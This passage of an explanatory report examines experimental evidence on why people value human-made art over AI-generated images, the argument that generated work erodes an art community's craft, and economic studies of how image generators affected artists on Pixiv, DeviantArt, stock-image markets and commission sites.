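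The plan for a larger follow-up, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), called for 252 bidders per group, enough to detect a difference half that size. Each bidder would get £12 and submit sealed bids for ten items. A random draw would then pick one round to count, and the highest bidder in each group of four would buy that item at the second-highest bid. Because a winner's own bid doesn't set the price, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The economists predicted that the AI label would lower bids. They have since titled another working paper *A Silver Lining?* (Hamburg University of Technology, 2026), so the first paper's "indifference" may not be their final conclusion.

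### Five possible reasons for the premium

Randomly assigning labels to pictures can show that belief about origin matters, but the label "AI" changes several beliefs at once. Viewers may think that the picture took no effort, that nobody meant anything by it, that a program could make a thousand more, that no artist touched it, or that a company they dislike profited from it. To separate the effects of these beliefs, experimenters have to vary one and hold the others constant.

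Psychologists have studied **effort** longer than the other explanations. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues proposed an "effort heuristic", in which people judge a thing's quality by how much work went into it. Participants rated the same poem or painting more highly if they believed it had taken longer to make. This effect appeared without any AI involved, so people may value human-made pictures more partly because they believe more work went into them.

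The evidence from AI pictures is suggestive. In a second study with 148 people, Bellaiche and colleagues asked how much effort each picture seemed to have taken. After they adjusted for other ratings, such as emotion and personal meaning, the human label increased liking only for pictures with the top effort score. Below that score, people liked AI-labeled pictures slightly more. But the same participants rated both effort and liking, and someone who likes a picture may well assume that it took work. The team also describes an earlier experiment by Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues in which videos of robots physically making the art reduced the prejudice against it. Viewers saw the art being made without a human artist, although a robot using a brush may have seemed somewhat human to them.

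A cleaner test would vary the maker and the hours separately. Participants would see the same picture, such as Jason Allen's, attributed to either an illustrator or a Midjourney user who spent either two hours or 80 on it. If participants rate the picture the same for both makers at equal hours, effort explains the premium.

The effects of **intention and story** are harder to establish. In the four experiments of *Defending humankind*, with 1,708 participants, people found the same artwork less creative when it was labeled as AI-made, and therefore felt less awe. This is consistent with the idea that viewers want a mind behind the picture. But when Bellaiche's participants could easily imagine a story in a picture, the AI label did not lower its adjusted liking scores and even raised them, which suggests that viewers can make up the story themselves.

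People can also give a maker more credit without enjoying the picture more. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* compared standard AI use with the use of AI personalized to its user. Participants gave users of personalized AI more credit for the achievement and more claim to authorship, but they didn't find the image more beautiful or more deserving of the name "true art". So the achievement account describes how people assign credit better than it predicts which pictures they enjoy.

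Rarity could matter because anyone can copy a file. Horton and colleagues partly controlled for this by telling 405 people that the paintings were oils on canvas for sale at a private gallery, with a catalogue number and dimensions. The AI label still lowered the price. Buyers might nevertheless worry that the program could paint another just like it, so a full test would also need to tell people how many similar works exist.

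The **contact with a person** explanation comes from research on originals. In 2012 George Newman and Paul Bloom reported five experiments with hypothetical originals and duplicates. People preferred the originals, which Newman and Bloom attributed partly to the original being a unique creative act and partly to the artist having physically touched it. Forgeries complicate such comparisons because they are dishonest and sell for less. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* describes how Ellen Winner and her colleagues tried to remove both complications by asking people to evaluate identical copies attributed to different makers. Physical touch can't explain a premium for a digital drawing, because no one has physically touched the file.

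Distinguishing dislike of AI from a preference for human work requires a third group of participants, who see no label. Compared with that group's ratings, lower ratings under an AI label show a penalty for AI, while higher ratings under a human label show a reward for human work. MIT Sloan reports that Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found only the reward. However, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, their paper, tested persuasive writing, and people may feel differently about art. Horton's team included unlabeled pictures, but most viewers probably assumed a person made them, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

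Dislike of AI art may affect people's moral judgment of a picture more than their opinion of how it looks. Scientific American describes experiments in which people who learned how AI art is made found it less morally acceptable but no less attractive. Learning that the pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised didn't undo the drop in moral acceptability. Someone can therefore oppose a generated picture because the model was trained on unlicensed work and still think the picture looks good.

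Of the five reasons, effort currently has the best support, because researchers have manipulated it directly. None of the experiments compares all five, so nobody knows how much each contributes to the extra value people place on a picture they believe a person made.

### Bias, or part of what people value

Many psychologists call the premium a bias, since the picture is the same under either label. This suspicion is much older than AI. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* cites an 1899 example from the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who compared a handmade silver spoon with a machine-made one of base metal. Even if nobody could tell them apart by looking, people would value the handmade spoon more once they knew which it was. Veblen thought this had a lot to do with displaying wealth.

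The opposing view is that origin can be part of what someone values. A perfect facsimile of a letter your grandmother signed has the same words and ink pattern as the original, but hardly anyone would call it a bias to prefer the one she signed. On this view, the psychologists measured a preference about a picture's history and mistook it for an error in judging its appearance.

The two readings predict different results. If the premium is an error, it should also affect ratings of qualities that don't depend on who made the picture, and to some extent it does. Some participants rate a picture as less colourful when it is labeled as AI-made, though the label can't change its colours. Context also affects ratings more than it should. In the experiment with 789 people, a human-labeled painting scored 4.85 for creativity after an AI-labeled one and 4.62 after another human-labeled one, although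 neither the painting nor its stated origin had changed.

But the largest effects are on skill and worth, where the label is relevant information. If a program produced the brushwork, the user didn't demonstrate any skill with a brush, and a lower rating for skill is correct. The participants who cut their estimate from 36 hours to 18 were, if anything, still guessing far too high for a machine. Price is ambiguous, because answering "How much money would this work be worth?" requires a forecast of the market. People with no preference of their own could still reasonably answer that buyers pay more for human art.

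A real preference should also persist when people think about it. Bellaiche's first study tested how well participants override a tempting wrong answer. Those who did better showed a slightly smaller gap in beauty ratings (*r* = −0.17), but not in profundity or worth. The correlation is weak and the analysis was exploratory, but the result is consistent with the beauty gap being partly a snap reaction and the other gaps being more considered.

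The evidence about money is the hardest to reconcile with the signed-letter view. People who truly value human origin ought to give something up for it, but Abel and Johnson's readers didn't, including those who said they cared. However, a grandmother's letter is precious because of who she is, and most people place very little value on a stranger's letter, an anonymous short story or a print by an unnamed student. These experiments are evidence against a large general premium for human-made work, but they don't test what people would pay for work by a particular artist they care about.

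The lower ratings for colour, and probably much of the small gap in beauty, are best explained as bias, while the lower ratings for skill are mostly sound inference. Lower ratings for worth are reasonable only if the buyer cares who made the picture. A community can't dismiss its members' preference for human work as prejudice just because the pixels are identical, or cite these experiments as proof that generated pictures look worse.

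### What strangers' ratings leave out

Most participants in these studies were paid to look at pictures by artists they had never heard of. Horton's team excluded anyone who recognized one of the images. That is good experimental practice, but it leaves out the familiarity with each other and each other's work that largely makes up an art community. A forum member may have watched someone struggle to draw hands for three years, so the drawing in which the hands finally come out right means something to that member that an outsider can't see.

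Commission buyers care about things that a one-to-seven rating of the finished image barely measures. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 members of a Chinese community for anime-style commissions, where buyers ask for birthday pictures, avatars and portraits of characters they have invented. Buyers said they valued the artist's labour and care, and that talking with the artist was an integral part of the commission. Their main objection was to artists misrepresenting the time and effort behind a picture, more than to AI itself. They also worried that an artist might feed their character designs into a model without permission.

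This evidence doesn't establish that members place a much larger premium on human-made work than strangers do. The 17 interviewees had all taken part in disputes over suspected AI use, so they probably cared more than most members. In Horton's experiments, participants with more artistic experience didn't show a reliably larger boost for human work after seeing an AI-labeled picture. De Rooij found weaker effects outside online studies, which suggests that some of the premium comes from the artificial setting of those studies.

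The labels also poorly match the decisions communities face. Many of the experiments present AI as an independent artist, which is one of De Rooij's own criticisms of the research, according to Dolan. Horton's "collaboration" label described a program "capable of imagining and painting entirely of its own accord". We can infer little from responses to that description about how a gallery's members would react to a friend who drew the character by hand and let a model fill in the trees.

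## The argument that generated work erodes a community's craft

According to the craft argument, accepting generated pictures may lead members of an art community to draw less, even if every generated picture is honestly labeled. This gives members a reason to exclude generated work, whereas they could prefer human-made pictures and still let other people post generated ones.

Jonathan Brennan, a visual artist, co-organises a Christmas market in Belfast that told traders not to sell AI-generated art in 2025. In The Star's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025), he said that people who make art with AI skip the "hard graft, discipline or potential happy accidents" of creative work. That is a complaint about what the person using AI misses. To justify a ban, the argument also has to show that other members lose something:

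1. An art community exists partly to build its members' skill.
2. Building skill takes years of practice, and members keep practising partly because the community rewards them with attention, feedback and standing.
3. When a community accepts generated work, some of these rewards go to people who haven't done the practice.
4. With smaller rewards, members practise less, and fewer newcomers learn to draw.
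5. So accepting generated work erodes the community's craft.

Suppose the members of a forum write 200 comments a week on 40 drawings, or five per drawing. If people add 60 generated pictures and members spread the same 200 comments evenly over all 100 pictures, each drawing gets two. But if the generated pictures attract new members who also comment on drawings, the artists may get as many comments as before.

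### Internal and external goods

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a "practice" can help describe what a community loses when its craft declines. *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, defines a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people gain goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend their abilities and their ideas of what is worth achieving. Chess, painting and the game of football are practices in this sense, but throwing a football with skill is not.

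MacIntyre imagined an adult who gives a clever seven-year-old candy for playing chess, and more candy for winning. As long as the child cares only about the candy, they have every reason to cheat if cheating will work. Later the child may come to value the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess develops, and would then miss out on these by cheating. Candy, money and fame are external goods because people can get them in other ways. The skill and imagination are internal goods, which people can get only by playing chess or a game very like it.

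A successful portrait painter can gain wealth and status, which are external goods. The internal goods are the excellence of the paintings and of the painter's performance, and what MacIntyre called "the good of a certain kind of life", meaning a life lived partly as a painter.

He added that people usually compete for external goods, so one person's gain is another's loss, while achieving an internal good benefits everyone in the practice. When J.M.W. Turner transformed the painting of the sea, other painters gained too. This helps explain why artists might resent losing a prize to a generated picture more than losing it to a better drawing. Either winner takes the prize, but the one who drew can show the others how to draw a difficult hand, while the one who generated a picture can teach them little about drawing. *Missing the point?* (2026), an essay on a University of Edinburgh blog,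 similarly argues that students who use AI uncritically may get the credential without the intellectual formation it is supposed to reflect.

Artists can still enjoy finally getting a hand right, whatever images other people generate. If generated work harms the people who draw, it does so mostly by reducing the attention, money and teaching that keep them drawing. The business ethicist Matthew Sinnicks discusses the objection to MacIntyre that productive crafts depend more closely on external goods, such as money, than activities like chess do. An illustrator who loses commissions may have to take another job and draw less, and so also lose internal goods, such as the satisfaction of drawing well.

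MacIntyre also distinguished practices, such as chess, from institutions, such as chess clubs. Institutions need money and status to survive, but pursuing them can corrupt the practice. A gallery website is also an institution, and generated uploads could increase its traffic even as fewer members drew. Rising traffic therefore wouldn't refute the craft argument.

### Objections to the premises

Some communities value images more than skill. Players in a tabletop role-playing group may share portraits of their characters because they want to see them, and the craft argument gives such a group no reason to ban generators. A general gallery has members who want to improve and members who just like looking at pictures. MacIntyre thought people without experience of a practice can't judge its internal goods. If so, artists have more authority than other members on what counts as good drawing,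 but that doesn't entitle them to decide what the gallery is for.

Another objection is that people have predicted the end of craft before. In 1859 the French poet Charles Baudelaire dismissed photography as a refuge for painters too untalented or too lazy to finish their studies. Painting survived, and photography developed standards of its own. Some artists were later similarly suspicious of digital painting. In *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art* (2026), the artist and curator Sarp Kerem Yavuz calls AI the latest in a long line of tools that began with the brush. Yavuz concedes that AI tools can be "shortcuts or substitutes for skill", but points out that people can also take careless photographs with a camera on automatic.

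A digital painter still has to draw, so most of the old skill carries over to the new tool. Photography doesn't require drawing, and communities usually gave photographs their own categories and judged them by other standards. Photography is therefore a better precedent for giving generated work its own section than for mixing it with drawings.

The survival of painting also doesn't show that every skill survived. *Is High Sketching Proficiency Still an Advantage?* (Islas Munoz, Lozano Robledo and Novoa Munoz, 2025) describes how computer-aided design spread through design schools from the late 1980s. Many schools taught the software in place of freehand sketching, partly to save money, and researchers later found that students drew poorly. Design continued, but fewer designers learned to sketch well. This is the kind of loss the craft argument predicts, although the schools had also cut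 sketching instruction.

Defenders of AI art also reply that prompting and editing are a craft. Johnny Sheridan, whose generated images caused a row when the Belfast Exposed photography gallery showed them in 2026, said that making them took "far more than pressing a button". A photographer who dislikes generative AI agreed with him in Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button*. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) provides some experimental support, as it found that 50 professional artists did better than laypeople at tasks using AI image tools.

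That result suggests some people use image models better than others, but the professionals had learned to make art without them. In a small pilot, Islas Munoz and colleagues had six people design a vehicle with an AI rendering tool. Three of the five without specialist training in vehicle sketching largely lost the intent of their sketches, and most of the final features came from the tool. The one trained sketcher kept control, but was also one of the researchers. If good prompting depends on an eye trained by drawing, a community that stops teaching people to draw may eventually get worse at prompting too.

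Prompting could still become a practice in MacIntyre's sense if people developed shared standards for it and taught each other to meet them. The community would then have a second craft, but this wouldn't replace what members lost if they drew less.

The premise that members will practise less is the easiest to doubt, because hobbyists can keep drawing no matter what other people post, and many draw for years with almost no audience. But artists do influence each other. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021, 13 of whom were still taking part in 2025, and found that peer influence often led them to adopt AI reluctantly. It is also enough for the argument if only some of the people who would have kept practising with more encouragement give up.

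There is little direct evidence that generated work erodes a community's craft. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals. One illustrator described "a lot of younger artists giving up", while another respondent, an illustrator and printmaker, said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers. Ninety-two percent of the sample strongly disliked generative AI, but the researchers warn that their recruitment may have attracted people with negative views.

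Applications to art school are a rough measure of whether young people still want to learn to make art. Fine-art programmes in New York City had a record surge in applications in 2025, according to *New York City art schools see surge in Gen Z applications* (Akers, 2025). Manar Balh, a painting student at the Pratt Institute, said that AI "doesn't feel like a reason to stop making art". Part of the surge may be explained by that year's high-school class, which was the largest in US history. People who apply to art school are also unusually committed. Upload counts cover more of a community's ordinary members, but someone who stops posting may still be drawing in private.

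### Whether image tools help beginners learn

Generated work could also erode craft more directly. A beginner who joins a community where many people use generators may start using one too, and so draw less. Whether this makes the beginner less skilled depends on how they use the generator.

Shen, Lee and He (2026), in *Generative AI in creative education*, studied 133 students on character-design and animation courses at a Chinese university, 74 of whom used AI in their final project. Instructors scored the projects without knowing who had used AI. Users scored 1.6 points lower out of 100 than similar non-users, though the margin of error included zero. Yet users rated their own gain in transferable skill about half a point higher on a five-point scale. AI use had no stable link with scores for technique, but users scored 1.3 points lower out of 20 for authorship, meaning visible evidence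 of the student's own decisions.

Students may therefore overestimate what they learn from AI. But the scores don't show how well the students can draw, because the projects could contain generated content. The students also chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) report a more favourable result in *Generative adversarial network-based creative synthesis and AI art creation*. They compared 60 children who had 12 weeks of AI-assisted art lessons with 60 who had traditional hand-drawing lessons. The AI group did better on creativity and aesthetics, and they also report improvement in work the children made without AI. But the gap in aesthetic scores was more than four standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a 12-week course. And the scores covered composition and colour, not the ability to draw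 a convincing figure.

Controlled experiments in other subjects give more reason for concern. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews a trial in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI. They did better than students without AI during practice, but worse once they had to work alone. A tutor that guided students through the work largely prevented the harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked the AI for help did worse after the experimenters removed it, and how much they reasoned for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they asked. These short-term results don't establish a lasting loss of skill, and they may not carry over to drawing, which also trains the hand and eye.

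Art teachers disagree about how beginners should use generators. In *AI与美术教育融合应规避人文性缺失* (2026), a newspaper essay on AI in art classes, the Chinese art educator Wang He criticises lessons in which pupils generate a design and then copy and retouch it. Wang prefers to have pupils design a flying machine by hand, have AI render it and then discuss the strengths and weaknesses of both versions. But a teacher in *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* (2025) thought that copying generated pictures could train basic skills in children who draw poorly. Artists have long learned by copying, and children who copy a generated picture still have to draw it themselves.

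AI could even add to the supply of feedback, which is scarce according to the craft argument. *Artly* (2026) describes a tool that comments on digital artists' work, and many of the artists who tried it accepted this use of AI. Its developers haven't yet tested whether the comments make anyone better at drawing.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of a group of beginners an image generator for several months, then having everyone draw from life without one. *Toward sustainable aesthetic education* describes a partly similar experiment, in which only one of two groups of students could use AI for a landscape sketch, but it was designed to measure critical thinking. For now, it is reasonable to expect that beginners who have a generator do their exercises will learn less than those who do the exercises themselves. There is much less reason to worry about someone who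 draws first and then asks a model for criticism.

### Training on artists' work without consent

Many artists, including RJ Palmer and the concept artist Karla Ortiz, also object that companies trained image models on their pictures without asking. One illustrator in the survey by Jiang and colleagues had experimented with the generators Midjourney and NightCafe while they were in development, but stopped after learning that the generators were using art "without permission of the artist".

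People often combine the craft argument with a complaint about consent, which has different premises. The complaint is that companies wronged artists by using their pictures without permission, that generated work draws on those pictures, and that a community shouldn't reward people for using such work against its own members. Because this doesn't depend on whether anyone draws less, someone who accepts it should object to a generated picture even in a community where everyone's drawing is improving.

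Human artists also learn from pictures without asking, but a person who studies a member's drawings still has to practise for years, and often joins the community and helps others. A company can copy millions of pictures and sell a product that competes with all the artists at once. The central disagreement is whether that difference in scale makes the copying wrong. A community can take a position without waiting for the courts, just as it can forbid tracing that the law might allow.

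The consent objection mostly wouldn't apply to a model trained only on work whose artists had knowingly agreed, so the community would need another reason to exclude its output. "Licensed" training data doesn't always meet that standard, because a website might rely on a clause in its terms of service, or a picture library might license images without asking the people who made them.

*Everyone in this AI art row has a point* (May, 2026) contrasts the row at Belfast Exposed with the reception of the artist Refik Anadol, who compiled his own training data and met no such backlash. This fits the view that critics care about consent, but Anadol's fame and the kind of work he makes may also explain the difference.

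The craft argument would apply to licensed and unlicensed models alike, because in both cases the user hasn't done the drawing and still competes for attention. A community that objects only to unlicensed training should therefore publish a list of acceptable models and ask members which one they used. That list won't be enough for a community that also wants to protect drawing, because members could still submit work generated with the listed models.

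## What happened to human artists' output where generated images arrived

According to the craft argument, members of an art community will draw less once generated pictures compete with theirs. To look for crowding out, where competing generated work reduces human artists' output or audience, economists have compared uploads, bookmarks and sales on several large websites before and after image generators arrived. On most of these sites, artists who didn't use AI posted or sold less than they otherwise would have. It is much less clear that they drew less, since nobody has counted the drawings in their sketchbooks.

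### Comparing the change in two groups

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because people post more or less art for many reasons, such as holidays, conventions and the start of the school year. Most of these economists therefore use difference-in-differences. They find a second group that shares those ups and downs but has little exposure to the generator, and use the change in its output to estimate how the first group's output would have changed without the generator.

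Suppose illustrators on a site averaged 10 uploads a month before a generator launched and 8 afterwards, while comic artists went from 5 to 4.5. Comic artists' uploads fell by 10%, so we would expect illustrators' to fall by 10% as well, to 9 a month, even without the generator. They posted 8, so the estimated effect of the generator is one fewer upload a month, or a drop of about 11%.

This comparison assumes that posting in the two groups would have kept following the same trend if the generator had never launched. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can check whether the trends matched before the launch. The comparison also assumes that the generator didn't affect the comparison group. If comic artists also posted less because of it, the estimated effect will be too small.

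### Pixiv after NovelAI

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, with more than 100 million registered users. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines what happened there after the subscription service NovelAI launched an image generator on October 3, 2022. The generator cost as little as $10 a month and was unusually good at anime characters. By November, generated work made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. The generators of 2022 couldn't keep characters looking the same in every panel, as comics require, so the study used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

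The study's main data cover about 10.5 million posts made between April 2021 and March 2023 by some 735,000 artists who were already on the site when NovelAI launched its generator. After the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends until then. Illustrators averaged 1.56 uploads a month, so the average loss was small, about one picture every six months.

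The most productive 1% of illustrators, who had posted about 12 or more pictures a month, cut their uploads the most, by about 15%. The rest of the more active half cut theirs by 7% to 10%, while the less active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped some less experienced artists with sketches or details, in ways that Pixiv's AI label doesn't capture.

They also report a larger fall, of 14.3%, among commercial illustrators, who linked to a shop or a paid subscription in more than half of their posts. This fall is relative to commercial comic artists, whose uploads grew by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists. The estimates imply that commercial illustrators' uploads held up slightly better than those of other illustrators, by about 6%, so the larger fall doesn't mean that people who sell their art gave up more readily than hobbyists.

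The audience for illustrations shrank more than the output did. Pixiv users can bookmark pictures to save them, and each illustration received 28% to 32% fewer new bookmarks a month than expected from the trend for comics. This comparison is slightly less reliable than the one for uploads, because bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch. The economists attribute that divergence to an unusually large comics convention in August 2022.

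If generated pictures caused these losses, the losses should have been largest where generated pictures were most common. Most pictures on Pixiv are fan art, so Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing franchises. The video game *Genshin Impact* attracted a lot of generated work, while the manga series *Detective Conan* attracted almost none. Their estimates imply that where members added one generated picture for every two illustrations they used to post, bookmarks fell by about 45% more, and uploads by about 7% more, than where there was no generated work. The pattern for bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the one for uploads might be (*p* = 0.075). This is good evidence that generated pictures drew attention away from fan artists, and weaker evidence that this is why the artists posted less.

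Hardly any of the artists already on Pixiv switched to AI. After the launch, only 0.49% of these illustrators and 0.27% of these comic artists posted mostly generated work. These figures wouldn't include artists who used AI only for a reference or a rough sketch. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted almost 90% of the generated pictures. The newcomers who mainly used AI averaged 15 uploads a month, about ten times as many as the established illustrators.

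Some illustrators adapted without using AI. Those whose usual subjects had attracted the most generated work began to avoid tags common on generated posts and drew fan art of slightly more franchises.

Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, found that 69,326 people began posting human-made work on Pixiv between January and April 2022. In the same months of 2023, 66,463 did, a fall of about 4% (the paper gives 4.3%). The number recovered after May 2023, when Pixiv banned the use of AI to imitate a particular artist's style and barred generated work from Fanbox, its subscription service. The timing suggests the rules made the site more attractive to people who draw, but there was no comparison group, and a difference this small could easily have another cause. People who posted both kinds of work were counted separately, so some of the missing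 newcomers may have been artists who also tried a generator.

Wei and Tyson found that accounts at least five years old stayed as active as before, which seems to conflict with the 10.1% fall. Both results can be true, because Kim and colleagues estimated the fall relative to comic artists. If uploads would otherwise have grown, illustrators could have posted as much as before and still shown a relative fall.

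Human artists on Pixiv kept a larger share of comments than of bookmarks. Weekly uploads rose from about 130,000 to 200,000 at their peak, while the total number of comments stayed about the same. By spring 2023, generated pictures made up nearly a third of uploads and earned a similar share of bookmarks, but only about 12% of comments. Human artists still received most of the comments, which weakens one part of the craft argument, since artists learn more from a comment than from a bookmark.

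### DeviantArt after DreamUp

On November 11, 2022, DeviantArt launched its own generator, DreamUp, and by default the training data included everything its members had posted. It reversed the default two days later, but many artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting in protest.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 artists who made physical objects such as jewelry, dolls and woodwork. None of them had posted AI work, and DeviantArt had featured all of them before 2021. After DreamUp arrived, the digital artists' output fell 21% relative to the craft artists'. Other methods of analysis put the fall between 10% and 19%. Part of this relative fall comes from the craft artists, who posted slightly more than before.

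DreamUp gave artists two reasons to post less. It made competing images easier to generate, and it raised the possibility that the company would train a model on whatever artists uploaded. Lin thinks concern about training better explains the fall in posting, and offers two pieces of evidence.

The first comes from 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram. The digital artists among them posted about 24% less on DeviantArt but showed no significant fall on Instagram, which suggests they kept making art and withheld it from DeviantArt. However, the Instagram estimate was a 6% fall, with a margin of error from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%. A drop in overall production as large as Pixiv's 10% is well within that range.

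Lin also found no significant fall in views or downloads per picture, which suggests that generated work didn't take the artists' audience. But this evidence is imprecise too. For views, the margin of error runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of more than a third, so the results are consistent with either no loss of audience or a sizeable one.

Another study separates the two motives better. According to Lin, Christian Peukert and colleagues studied a stock-photo site that released 25,000 of its images for AI research. Photographers with pictures in the release cut their new uploads by 40% and were more likely to leave the site. They faced much the same competition as photographers whose pictures weren't in the release, so competition probably doesn't explain the difference. Artists evidently withhold work because of training alone. The consent objection therefore has practical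 consequences for a gallery, even if generated pictures take no viewers from its members.

Lin's 21% isn't directly comparable with the 10.1% on Pixiv. Lin chose artists good enough for the site to feature, and Kim and colleagues found the biggest falls among the most productive artists. They warn that studies of prominent artists may overstate the average effect. But Lin collected the data about ten months after DreamUp's launch. The angriest artists may have deleted their accounts by then, which would make the fall look too small.

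### Artists who took up generators

About 11% of the artists in Lin's sample had posted at least one picture tagged as AI. Among these adopters, those already on the site before 2021 increased their output by 55% to 60%. The adoption rate is much higher than Pixiv's partly because one tagged picture was enough to count as an adopter, whereas on Pixiv more than half of an artist's posts had to be generated.

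Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, followed more than 53,000 artists on a large art-sharing site, including about 5,800 known to have adopted generative AI. Adopters' output jumped at first and then settled at about 25% above its earlier level. By the sixth month, about 3% of views of their work led to a "favourite", up from 2%. Artists chose when to adopt the technology, possibly during a burst of enthusiasm that would have raised their output anyway. Zhou and Lee checked for this in several ways and concluded that it didn't explain the results.

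Adopters' pictures also became more alike. Zhou and Lee measured how different each picture's subject and visual style were from those of other pictures, and found that both differences shrank on average. The most unusual subjects became more unusual, but the most unusual visual styles became less unusual. Wei and Tyson similarly found a narrower range of themes on Pixiv after generators arrived, mainly because of more adult content and more female characters.

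In a follow-up, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) asked whether AI helped artists find new ideas or just let them make more attempts. They counted pictures whose subject matter lay at the outer edge of everything the artist's group had posted. Adopters produced more of these pictures in total, but they were a smaller proportion of adopters' work. The researchers found no sign that people and AI working together gained anything beyond the extra volume.

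Upload counts are a poor guide for a gallery that wants to protect drawing, because even an individual artist can upload more while drawing less.

### Stock images and commissions

Unlike gallery artists, who mostly compete for attention, sellers of stock images compete for money. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace where businesses and journalists license these images. In December 2022 it began to accept generated images if sellers labeled them, but kept them out of certain markets, such as those for pictures containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam used these markets as the comparison group. This comparison is cleaner than one between illustrations and comics, because a written rule kept generated images out, regardless of what the models could draw at the time. The site also sets the same price for every image, so sellers couldn't respond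 by undercutting each other.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, a talk on the same marketplace, gave updated estimates:

| Change after the site admitted generated images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +78% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Human-made images produced | About 800 fewer a month | −15% |
| Sellers of human-made images | −23% | −29% |
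| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | Substantial fall | −28% |

The estimates have changed a lot in a year, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the pattern is the same. Buyers got more choice and bought more pictures, while human-made images lost sales and many of the people selling them left the market. In small niche markets, production shifted almost completely to generated images. Some of those sellers may have started using AI, and others may have moved into the protected markets. If so, the comparison would exaggerate the losses, because the sales of those who moved would count as growth in the comparison group.

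Someone who needs a picture of a person at a petrol pump for an article usually doesn't care who made it. The market for stock images therefore shows what can happen to human artists when buyers care little whether a person made the image. Someone commissioning a piece may care more, because they have chosen a particular artist.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies commissions on Mihuashi, a Chinese site where clients post a description and price range, and artists offer to do the work. Hackers leaked NovelAI's model on October 6, 2022, three days after its launch, and it spread quickly in China, where access to foreign generators had been limited. The paper compares full-body anime characters, which the model drew well, with wallpapers, which it didn't. It reports that average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121%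 and total revenue rose by 56%.

These three figures can't all be right. If prices fell by 64% and orders rose by 121%, revenue would fall by 20% (0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80). The paper estimates changes in the natural logarithms of price, orders and revenue but mistakenly reports them as percentages, an approximation that works only for small changes. A drop of 0.643 in the logarithm of price is a fall of 47%, since *e*^−0.643 is about 0.526. The same conversion gives a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue, which are consistent with the fall in price (0.526 × 3.35 = 1.76).

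Even the corrected figures need caution. They include requests that no artist completed, and value each request at the bottom of the client's price range. For completed orders alone, the estimates imply that prices fell by 39%, orders rose by 223% and revenue roughly doubled. The comparison also covers only two types of commission, so anything else that affected either type in the autumn of 2022 would look like an effect of AI. For example, a popular new game could increase demand for character portraits.

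The average price can fall without artists cutting their rates. If a site has ten orders at 1,000 yuan and then gains ten small ones at 200, the average drops by 40% although every original client pays the same as before. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the growth came from cheap personal orders, while prices for commercial work stayed fairly stable. The cheap orders are good for artists if they come from people who could never afford a portrait before, but bad if the buyers would otherwise have paid full price.

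Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newcomers with generators didn't take over the market. But the registration date doesn't show how an artist made the pictures. Some established artists may have filled the extra orders by retouching generated images, in which case they earned more while drawing less for each commission.

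More recent reports from freelancers are gloomier. Professional artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues reported fewer job opportunities and more stress because of generative AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh who sell design, writing and other services online. One complained that "now people are designing logos for one, two, three dollars". He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Clients also used AI to bargain. When one freelancer asked why an offer was so low, the client replied that they could do the job with AI too. A client can push a price down this way without generating anything, so the effect would not appear in any of the studies of uploads.

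### Whether the comparisons from 2022 still hold

All the launches in these studies date from late 2022. Even the 2026 version of the Pixiv paper uses data only up to March 2023, because Pixiv changed its rules on generated work that May.

Comics were a reasonable comparison group for those six months, though the technical barrier that protected them was already weakening. Zhou and Lee mention add-ons that let models produce specific content consistently, and Zhou and colleagues list other tools that gave users more control over composition. Current models can keep a character consistent, so comic artists now face much more competition from AI than they did in 2022.

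This doesn't undermine the original estimate, but the same comparison would no longer work. Suppose generators now reduced illustrators' uploads by 20% and comic artists' by 15%. Comparing the two groups would suggest a fall of only about 6%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the effect had faded. Lin's craft artists would still make a fairly good comparison group, since an image model can't make a necklace, although it can generate a convincing photograph of one.

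The effect may have grown or shrunk since then. Generated pictures are better and cheaper, which should increase the competition. But many sites have introduced filters or bans, viewers may have lost interest in the most common styles, and some of the artists who minded most have left. The 10.1% fall is an estimate for the first six months on one site, and it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast.

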